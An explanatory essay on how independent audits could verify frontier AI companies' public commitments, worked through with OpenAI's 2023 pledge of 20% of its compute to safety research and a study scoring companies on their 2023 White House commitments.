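# Auditing AI Companies' Public Commitments: How Audits Can Be Designed and What Records They Need

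## What it takes to verify a company's promise

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promise the public and governments that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, pay for safety research, protect their systems from theft and let outside experts examine their work. Many have gathered such promises into a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

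Public commitments are easy for a company to make and hard for anyone else to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. One way to do this is an audit, in which an independent party examines evidence in a structured way and states a conclusion based on set criteria. Accounting and medical device manufacturing have long used audits, and much of the vocabulary for checking AI companies comes from those fields.

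### Kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in what would count as keeping them, and so in what a checker has to see.

| The company promises | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| to do something | It will test every model before release. | Dated test results for every release |
| to spend something | It will give a fixed share of its computing power to safety research. | Usage records, and a clear total from which to take the share |
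| to refrain | It will not release a model above a stated level of danger without safeguards. | A complete list of releases, including quiet ones to a few partners |
| to disclose | It will publish a report on each new model's abilities and limits. | The published report, and the facts behind it |

Promises to disclose are the easiest for an outsider working alone to verify, because anyone can see that a report is missing. For other promises, a lack of public evidence proves little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores AI companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023, based on what the companies published, but only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company could have kept all the others and left no public trace. Promises not to do something are also hard to verify, because no document proves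 that something never happened, so the checker needs a full list of what did happen.

### Why a company's word is weak evidence

The people who carry out a safety framework know things that almost nobody else knows, which Homewood and colleagues call an information asymmetry. Those who lack this knowledge include customers, governments and rival developers, but also the company's own board, senior managers and employees on other projects. A chief executive could therefore be mistaken when sincerely assuring the public that every model was tested.

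The company also gains from being believed. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They add that a careless developer can make the same claim as a careful one while spending less on safety work. If both would issue the same statement, readers can learn very little from it about which kind of company wrote it.

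Auditors call what leaders offer in such cases a management assertion, and they accept it as modest evidence. The general rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for examining matters other than past financial accounts, and in its accompanying framework. The board generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from outside the organisation, when the examiner observes something directly instead of asking about it, and when someone wrote it down at the time. A spokesperson's statement some months later that "we tested it" meets none of these conditions.

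Some of the evidence needed to verify a company's promise can't be published safely, because it would help thieves or competitors or show criminals how to get around safeguards. Much of the evidence also takes an expert to interpret. These problems have led to interest in examiners who see confidential material and report a conclusion that others can use.

### The 2020 papers

Most later writers trace the idea of holding AI developers to checkable claims to two papers from early 2020. Both papers responded to ethics principles, since safety frameworks did not yet exist. Companies and public bodies had issued dozens of statements about fairness, privacy and safety, and critics complained that nobody could tell whether the principles changed anything.

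In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a company's own audit team check each product against the company's declared principles before launch. They argued that outside auditors usually arrived after the harm and could only query the finished product. In their five-stage procedure, the auditors decide which principles apply and who might be harmed; map who built what and interview those people; collect the documents; test the system; and compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. They tried the procedure on two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool for screening reports of child abuse, and acknowledged that the audit of the screening tool might lead to the project's cancellation.

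They borrowed the design history file from the medical device industry. It is a running collection of documents from which a later reader can reconstruct the important decisions. They warned that an auditor may find the documents scattered across teams, or find none. They also acknowledged that the whole scheme is weakened because internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and the audit can become a way to protect the company's reputation.

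Three months later, a large group from companies, universities and research institutes published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). The paper focused on verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out to be false and whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and argument. It observed that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and engineering norms around it, rather than its publicity about safety. The paper's ten recommendations aimed to build something similar for AI through institutions (a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits), software (standards for audit trails) and hardware (at least one laboratory measuring, in great detail, the computing power used by a single project).

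The 2020 group acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and it left open who would pay for audits. Progress since then has been slow. Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing of frontier developers, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025, though they saw a growing field of outside assessment to build on.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria (reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry, *Audit*). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) breaks an assurance engagement into five elements: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. *The five elements*, from the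 Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the same scheme in plainer words. The three parties are the company, the examiner and the readers. Adding the examiner and the readers to the other four elements gives six things to look for in any audit: subject, criteria, evidence, examiner, conclusion and readers.

Suppose a company announces, "We test every model before release." An audit would examine the company's conduct over some period, such as a calendar year, rather than the safety of any particular model. The auditor would still need to establish which models the promise covers, because a frontier developer keeps many versions at once, including preview builds for partners, variants for single customers, and internal research models. "Every model" might mean all of these or only the one launched publicly.

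The examiner judges the evidence against criteria, which are testable statements, and the sentence as it stands does not supply them. "Test" could mean a month of attacks by specialists or an afternoon with a standard set of questions. IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations and asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different examiners would reach similar results. A usable criterion might be: for each model version that anyone outside the company could use during the year, staff completed the tests on a named list, and a named manager signed the results, before the first outside use. The company may write this itself, since ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) accept an organisation's own policies as audit criteria.

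The examiner would want a list of releases, drawn from whatever system grants outside access, and test results with dates that nobody could have altered afterwards. Starting from the releases and looking for the matching tests would reveal any model that was released untested, which an examiner who started from the test reports would miss. IAASB cautions that a larger quantity of evidence may not make up for poor quality. It also says that a claim about a whole period is generally harder to support than a claim about a single day, which matters here because a promise about "every model" covers a period.

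Under the same standard, the examiner cannot be the party responsible for the subject, the party that commissions the work or one of its intended readers. That excludes the company's own safety team, however skilled. The company can still choose and pay the examiner, as in financial auditing. The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

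The examiner's written conclusion states whether the company met the criteria, for example that it completed the listed tests before first outside use for eleven of twelve versions. The conclusion covers only the year in question. Its wording depends on the assurance level, which is how much confidence the examiner's access, time and methods can support. An examiner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Being unable to tell whether the company kept its promise is a legitimate result, and it is different from finding that the company broke it.

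Finally, ICAEW notes that an engagement meets the international framework only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party, but a company's board can fill that role when management is responsible for the work. An audit can therefore meet the framework without its results ever reaching the public. This is a serious gap when the promise was made to the public, because outsiders have only the company's word that the audit went well.

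### Following a policy, and having a good one

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own policy. An adequacy review asks whether the policy is good enough. Homewood and colleagues keep the two apart, and for good reason, since a company can pass one and fail the other. A developer that promises a single ten-minute test, and runs it every time, complies perfectly. Another might fall short of an ambitious policy and still take more care than the first. (They say "review" and not "audit" because "audit" tends to suggest a legal duty, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.)

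When a policy is vague, it is hard to check compliance without also judging whether the policy is adequate. Homewood and colleagues cite the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, in which the company called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and a clause in Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. A reviewer cannot find a company in breach of a clause that only says what it "may" do. Either the reviewer reports that compliance is impossible to determine, or someone decides what the clause ought to require and so begins to judge adequacy. Homewood and colleagues would prefer companies to commit to consulting outside experts if specified conditions are met.

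### Reading the policy, and testing what people do

A written policy shows what a company intends to do. To find out what it actually does, a reviewer needs controls to examine, which are the specific steps or technical measures that carry out a commitment. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough to use, stays accurate after launch, and one control is that two team members are assigned to monitor it. A reviewer can confirm from documents that the policy provides for two monitors. To test practice, the reviewer would ask who the monitors were in March and what they did when the model changed. Accountants similarly distinguish between a report on whether a control is well designed and a report on whether it worked throughout a period.

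*Auditing AI Companies' Public Commitments* sorts a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company means to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show that a process exists. Operational sources include staff interviews and direct observation of the work, and technical sources range from system logs to tests of the live systems. Each tier gives more confidence than the last but has greater drawbacks. Reviewers with more access can leak more information, and the paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also hold back in interviews because they fear for their jobs or because a delayed launch would hurt everyone's pay.

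Under the same paper's "minimalist" option, a reviewer reads only structural sources and grades the framework's commitments as written, and the company may announce that a review took place. The company could truthfully call this a third-party compliance review, but the public would learn almost nothing from it about the company's practice.

### Testing a model, and auditing a company

*Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes model audits, which measure what a system can do and where it fails, from governance audits of the organisation that provides it and application audits of products in use. *Audit Cards* (2025) counts formal model evaluation, the most common kind of outside test, as a model audit. Evaluators can learn a great deal this way about how a model behaves, but not whether the company tested it before release, since the company could have released a harmless model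 without testing it or a dangerous one after running every test on the list.

In 2026, Brundage and colleagues gave the name "abstraction error" to treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An evaluator may examine the flagship product while a riskier version runs inside the company. Engineers may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the result no longer describes what customers use. The public interface may be well defended while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, sit on a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should make the company their main unit of assessment and examine its models, computing hardware and decision-making together.

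Verifying a company's promise is demanding, and the company has a say in whether the audit happens at all. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that an auditor can test a system's behaviour without the company's approval, but needs the company's cooperation to audit the organisation behind it. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only the same access as ordinary users.

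## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety research

Auditors can't check a promise about computing power by using a company's models, because a chatbot's answers don't reveal how its maker divides up its chips. The best-known promise of this kind dates from July 5, 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment research team. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). They gave themselves four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it would set aside for this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

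Compute here means the processing capacity of the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that developers use to train and run their models. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's remark on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The pledge gives a number, a period and a purpose, but leaves much unspecified. "Secured to date" could mean only the chips OpenAI was running that July, or also chips on order. "Over the next four years" sets an end date, July 2027, but no amount for any single year. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so it was promising computing power to a problem rather than a team. It also described the team's work as adding to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer, which suggests that it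 did not intend those efforts to count toward the 20%.

Press reports made the wording even less clear. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years". This leaves out "to date", so a reader could easily take the pledge to cover every chip OpenAI would acquire until 2027, a far larger amount.

### What the team received

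Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company told the rest of the team, which numbered about 25, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, gives the fullest account of what became of the pledge. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the promised amount. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, or "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. According to these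 sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

One source also said nobody ever set a clear metric for the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

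Kahn's sources were in a good position to know how much computing power the team got. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. At the time, the company's exit agreements threatened former staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised it. Some of the sources may have had grievances, but their account agrees with what Leike wrote under his own name. The sources differed mainly over timing. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

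Their evidence is weaker on whether OpenAI broke its promise. The pledge allowed other teams' alignment work to count, and people close to one team of 25 would not necessarily know what the rest of the company was running. OpenAI, which did know, did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In April 2026 The New Yorker reportedly put the share at 1% to 2%, which would be well below even the 5%-a-year version of the pledge.

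### OpenAI's replies

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman and asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If it did, they wanted to know what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if it did not, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

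OpenAI answered yes in a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company would uphold its promise to put 20% of its computing resources towards safety-related research over multiple years. But in the letter, OpenAI limited the promise to computing power it had secured by July 2023, and maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company. In a post the next day, which NDTV reproduced, Altman left out this limit and described the commitment as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

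In 2023 OpenAI promised the computing power to research on systems that did not yet exist, but the new description of its purpose, "safety efforts across the entire company", could also cover content filters, abuse monitoring and testing before release. A company with hundreds of millions of customers would have to pay for much of that work anyway. Under a broad enough definition, OpenAI might have been partway to meeting its pledge on the day it announced it.

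Former OpenAI staff testified under oath when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company came to trial in spring 2026. According to NeuronFeed, a small technology news site, the former safety researcher Rosie Campbell, whose team had closed along with Superalignment, testified that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization". Her testimony fits what Kahn's sources said about the company's priorities, but it does not show how many chips anyone received. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

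### The pledge in chip-hours

Without the missing metric, the pledge could mean very different amounts of computing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose OpenAI had 50,000 identical chips in July 2023 and ran them all continuously for four years. At 8,760 hours a year, the chips would supply 438 million chip-hours a year, or 1,752 million over the four years. The pledge might then mean 20% of the four-year total, or 20% of one year's capacity, spread over four years.

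| | The 20% is a share of | Chip-hours owed in total | Chip-hours a year, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | four years' capacity | 350.4 million | 87.6 million (20% of each year) |
| Reading B | one year's capacity | 87.6 million | 21.9 million (5% of each year) |

Suppose safety research uses 2% of the chips' time, or 8.76 million chip-hours a year, for a total of 26.28 million after three years. To keep the promise under Reading A, the company would have to provide another 324.12 million chip-hours in the fourth year, or 74% of that year's capacity. Under Reading B, it would need to provide 61.32 million, or 14%. A determined company could manage 14%, but it is hard to imagine one giving safety researchers three-quarters of these chips for a year.

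By the fourth year, however, a growing company would own or rent many more than 50,000 chips. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is roughly tripling each year. If capacity in the example also tripled every year, the fourth year's total would be 11,826 million chip-hours. The outstanding amount would then be less than 3% of that total under Reading A and about 0.5% under Reading B. Delay therefore reduces the share of its compute that a growing company needs to keep this kind of promise. Anyone who took OpenAI to mean 20% of all the compute it would use over the four years would expect 3,504 million chip-hours, ten times as much as under Reading A and forty times as much as under Reading B.

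Delay also makes the pledged compute less useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a developer might divide its compute, in which safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later dangers. In a scenario where developing at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, shifting compute from customers to safety research early lowers that probability to 51%. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but timing matters regardless, because safety research done in 2027 comes too late to help with a model released in 2025.

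### What an auditor could conclude after one year

An auditor at the end of the first year would find 8.76 million chip-hours of safety research. That is a tenth of what an even pace would require under Reading A and two-fifths under Reading B. The company has not broken its promise, though, because it never promised an even pace. A company that had done no safety research for three years could still satisfy Reading A by giving it 80% of the original chips throughout the fourth year.

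If use stayed at 2%, the auditor could not conclude that the promise had become impossible to keep under Reading A until about fourteen weeks into the fourth year, or under Reading B until about six weeks before the deadline. By then, the finding would be of little use to anyone who had relied on the promise.

After one year, the auditor could still report more than that the company was not yet in breach. The auditor could state the amount used, compare it with what an even pace would require under each reading, and describe the company's plan for the remaining three years. If managers had already reserved capacity for safety research in later budgets, that would be evidence that they meant to catch up. If they had no plan, or had never decided which reading to follow, the auditor could report that too.

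### What companies disclose now

Three years after the pledge, developers have begun to publish a few figures about safety and compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that frontier developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot from inside the company. Anthropic estimated that safety work took up about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal data so they can monitor such measurements.

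OpenAI said in August 2026 that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a different figure from the 20% it pledged in 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a running total for that pledge, or a figure for safety research's share of its compute comparable to Anthropic's.

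Two companies' percentages may be impossible to compare even if both are accurate. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research and development compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers, while OpenAI's pledge was a share of all the compute it had secured. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a common format in which each company would account for all its compute, perhaps every two weeks. In its made-up example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse and 21% to serving customers, with 7% idle. If the "other research" is all safety research, the company can truthfully say that safety gets 4% of all its compute or 6% of its research and development compute. It can also say 11% if it adds the misuse classifiers to both the safety work and the research and development total.

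The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes compute allocation requirements for frontier companies. Gan describes the group's plan as including minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. A government that set such a minimum would face the same measurement problems as someone trying to check OpenAI's pledge.

### Designing the audit

An auditor must first establish the total computing power to which the 20% applies. Ideally, a company would record this total in chip-hours on the day it makes the promise and list the contracts behind it. For the 2023 pledge, an auditor would have to reconstruct the total from purchase orders and rental agreements dated on or before July 5, 2023, and ask OpenAI to state in writing which reading of the pledge it accepts. Counting only the chips a company owns could understate the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*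 (2026) distinguishes between the compute a developer uses and the compute it owns, and notes that some developers mainly rent from cloud companies.

Chip-hours also need a conversion rate, because an hour on an old chip provides less computing power than an hour on a new one. Suppose a company gives its safety researchers a fifth of its chips, but these are old and run at a quarter of the speed of the rest. The researchers have 20% of the chip-hours but only about 6% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen propose that companies convert all chip-hours into a single unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion rates.

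The company and the auditor then need a definition of safety research, preferably one that predates the audit. They could start from OpenAI's announcement, which lists, among other things, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, searching automatically for problematic behaviour, and deliberately training misaligned models to test whether its methods detect them. But using AI to evaluate other AI systems could also lead to a better product. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that they have no crisp definition. Their rule makes sense when the aim is to limit capabilities research, because it makes such research harder to disguise. For a safety pledge it may be too strict, and it would probably exclude part of what the Superalignment team was set up to do. A fairer method is to sort computing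 jobs into safety research, mixed work and everything else, and to report the safety total with and without the mixed work.

Most of the evidence will come from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips and logs when each one ran. Dean and Larsen list what such a log should contain for a research job, including the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and links to any other jobs it started. An auditor would want a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and would check it against documents from outside the company.

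In the invented example, contracts and cloud invoices show 438 million chip-hours in a year. If the scheduler logs show 350 million hours of work and 40 million hours of idle time, 48 million are missing. That is more than twice what Reading B requires in an even year. The missing hours might have gone to repairs or to a cluster that uses different software. They might also have gone to capabilities research run outside the main system, which would make the safety share look larger than it was. Dean and Larsen count compute outside the company's own records among the loopholes that worry them most.

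An auditor can't read every job, so they take a sample. The chance of choosing a job should depend on how much compute it used. Otherwise, the sample will consist mostly of trivial experiments rather than the few large runs that use most of the compute. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects chosen this way from the work a company classes as non-capabilities research. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. It would be much worse at measuring how much compute was mislabelled. Finding three mislabelled projects out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%, so the auditor would then need to look at many more. The auditor could also start with the largest jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever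 Politicians Are* suggests this approach for government inspectors looking for prohibited capabilities research.

### Relabelling

The easiest way to meet a pledge like OpenAI's is to relabel ordinary work as safety research, and nobody has to lie to do it. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a manager who is short of a 20% target will be tempted to count every doubtful case as safety research. Dean and Larsen likewise think that companies could misclassify capabilities research without intending to deceive anyone.

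An auditor can check for relabeling by applying the company's current definition to the year before the pledge. If safety research appears to have grown from 2% to 15% of compute, but was already 14% the year before under the new definition, the company has mostly changed its labels. This comparison is especially relevant to OpenAI, which said the new team's work would be in addition to what it was already doing. The auditor can also trace how a job's results were used. If a large "safety" run produced training data for the next commercial model, it belongs with the mixed work. Another check is to ask the people who ran the job what it was for, without their managers in the room.

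OpenAI's monitoring system shows how much the definition of safety research can matter. If monitoring added 20% to the computing power a company used for everything else, it would take up 20 of every 120 chip-hours, or about 17% of the total. A company that counted those hours could come close to a 20% pledge without doing any safety research. The monitoring might even do more good than the research, but it isn't what OpenAI said in July 2023 it would use the computing power for.

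### Refused requests

Usage records don't show why a safety team used so little computing power. The team may have had few experiments that needed large numbers of chips, or it may have asked for ten times as much and managers may have refused. An audit should therefore cover requests as well as use. For each request, the auditor would want the date, the amount, the purpose, the decision, who made it and the reason given. If OpenAI had kept and released such a list, it would have settled much of what Kahn had to piece together from anonymous sources.

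The list of refusals can mislead, because a team that expects to get half of what it requests will ask for double, and a team that has been refused all year may stop asking. The auditor should therefore compare the refusals with what other teams requested and received in the same quarter, and interview the researchers about experiments they never proposed.

An audit like this will not produce an exact percentage. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, where companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, an auditor could not tell a 17% share from a 20% share. The auditor could still easily tell 2% from 20%, which is roughly the gap in dispute over OpenAI's pledge.

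Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish their figures where a false statement carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 law requires, and moving to financial filings or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

### Pledges of money

The same steps work for pledges of money, and most are easier. Auditors need no conversion rate for dollars, large companies already keep accounts for outside auditors, and both the donor and the recipient have a record of a grant.

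In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). An auditor would first settle whether the $1 billion means grants announced, signed or paid, by what date, and for which purposes. The auditor would then match grant agreements with bank transfers and ask a sample of recipients to confirm what they received. To test for relabelling, the auditor would look for donations the foundation had planned before the pledge and for free use of OpenAI's products valued at full retail price. If there was a shortfall, records of rejected applications would help show whether the foundation turned away good applicants or could not find any.

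A pledge of a percentage still needs a fixed total, and spending in this industry grows so fast that an old total soon becomes tiny by comparison. Josh You's analysis puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic made no pledge like OpenAI's, but 20% of its 2023 spending would have been about $87 million, less than it spent in an average day of that quarter.

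Musk's support for OpenAI shows how a pledge can lead to a dispute over its terms. He put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to KTVU. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that a lawyer for the company questioned him at the trial in April 2026 about whether he had backed off his financial commitment, and that Musk called some of the questions "unfair" and "misleading". Bank records can establish how much he paid, but not whether he paid what he had promised, unless somebody also recorded the amount, the deadline and any conditions at the time.

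## Scoring the 2023 White House commitments from public evidence

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

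The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so it would not have applied to a new model that matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford tried to do so from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 items and scored all 16 companies on each.

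| The companies promised to | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), with outside experts too | 3 | 35% |
| share information about risks with governments and each other | 4 | 53% |
| protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
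| report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| prioritise research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| apply AI to society's greatest challenges, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

### How the scoring worked

The three-page White House document did not specify how much a company had to do to meet each commitment. The researchers took the text of each item from the commitments, then wrote their own criteria for meeting it. They refined these criteria during scoring as disagreements came up. An auditor would normally settle the criteria before scoring, so that nobody could adjust the standard to fit the evidence.

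The researchers accepted only information that a company had deliberately published about itself by December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They used an AI search tool to help find documents, but also searched by hand and reviewed the results themselves. Where an item concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

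A company got one point for an item if its documents showed that it met the criteria, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 company-item pairs independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. For comparison, two people who each awarded points at random half the time would agree on about 50%. The whole group then discussed the disputed scores and published a reason for every final score.

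OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. OpenAI and the five other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 60%. Part of the members' lead comes from the rubric, which gave each of them two points for belonging to the Forum.

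The scoring also partly explains the high average for AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies made no models that produced either, and the researchers gave them all four points by default. Without those items, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%, and Inflection's from 37% to 27%.

### From a promise about weights to a score

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised the White House that they would keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", establish "a robust insider threat detection program" and limit access to "those whose job function requires it". The researchers made each of these phrases a separate scoring item. To earn the point for access, a company had to show that it restricted the weights, not just data or code, to authorised staff who needed them for their work.

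OpenAI earned this point by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can access sensitive resources, including model weights. It also earned the point for a secure environment, but the researchers found no evidence of a program to detect insider threats. OpenAI therefore scored two out of three, or 67%.

Anthropic also scored 67%, but it missed a different item. It lost the access point because its description of access controls did not specifically mention weights. It was the only developer whose documents indicated that it had an insider risk program. Cohere lost the access point too, because its statement about restricted access concerned cloud infrastructure. Google received the point, but this looks doubtful by the researchers' own criterion, because the published reason is only that Google limits access to necessary personnel "for business purposes".

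This commitment had the lowest average of the eight, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The figures differ because of Palantir, which the researchers did not consider a developer of frontier models. They scored it zero for the lower figure and gave it full marks by default for the higher one. Leaving Palantir out, which seems fairer, would make the average 18%.

### What a zero means

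A zero means the researchers did not find enough published evidence, whether or not the company had done the work. For example, IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers, but they scored zero on protecting model weights because they did not clearly disclose that they protect their own models in the same way.

Some companies scored zero on a criterion despite reporting relevant work. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security, as the criteria required. Apple lost the same point for a similar reason.

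A point is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because it usually rests on a management assertion. Anthropic earned a point for an insider risk program because a policy mentions one, but an auditor would want to know who ran the program and what it had caught. The researchers also gave credit for good steps without subtracting for bad ones. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

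### Publicity and conduct

One objection is that this method rewards companies for disclosure. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on model weight security, while a company with poor security could score 100% by publishing three well-chosen sentences.

The researchers accept much of this, including that complete openness about security could make weights easier to steal. They still think it is fair to judge companies by what they publish, because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. Using only the companies' own disclosures also lets each company control its score. For each point on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

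This is a good argument for expecting companies to disclose more, but the scores still measure disclosure rather than conduct. For example, the researchers gave OpenAI a point for advancing safety research because of its safety framework. Fortune had already reported that managers were refusing the Superalignment team's requests for computing power, but the rules on evidence excluded press reports.

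A zero is stronger evidence that a company broke a commitment if a company that kept it would have had reason to publish the evidence. A reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody knows about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment probably had little to offer. A company that publishes nothing has broken the commitment to public reporting. A zero on insider threats is much weaker evidence, because a company might have a good program and prefer not to discuss it. The overall percentage combines all these scores, so it is less informative than the individual ones.

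### Making commitments easier to check

The researchers recommend that governments ask for more precise commitments that state a specific goal and what evidence would show the company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company, since it makes little sense to ask a company that develops no models to protect model weights. Finally, they want companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, and to explain what they changed because of the commitment, so that they don't take credit for something they were already doing.

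For model weights, a company might promise that by a certain date only people on an approved list will be able to copy them. It might also promise to publish, every six months, the number of people on the list and the date of its last outside security test. This information would be of little use to someone trying to steal the weights.

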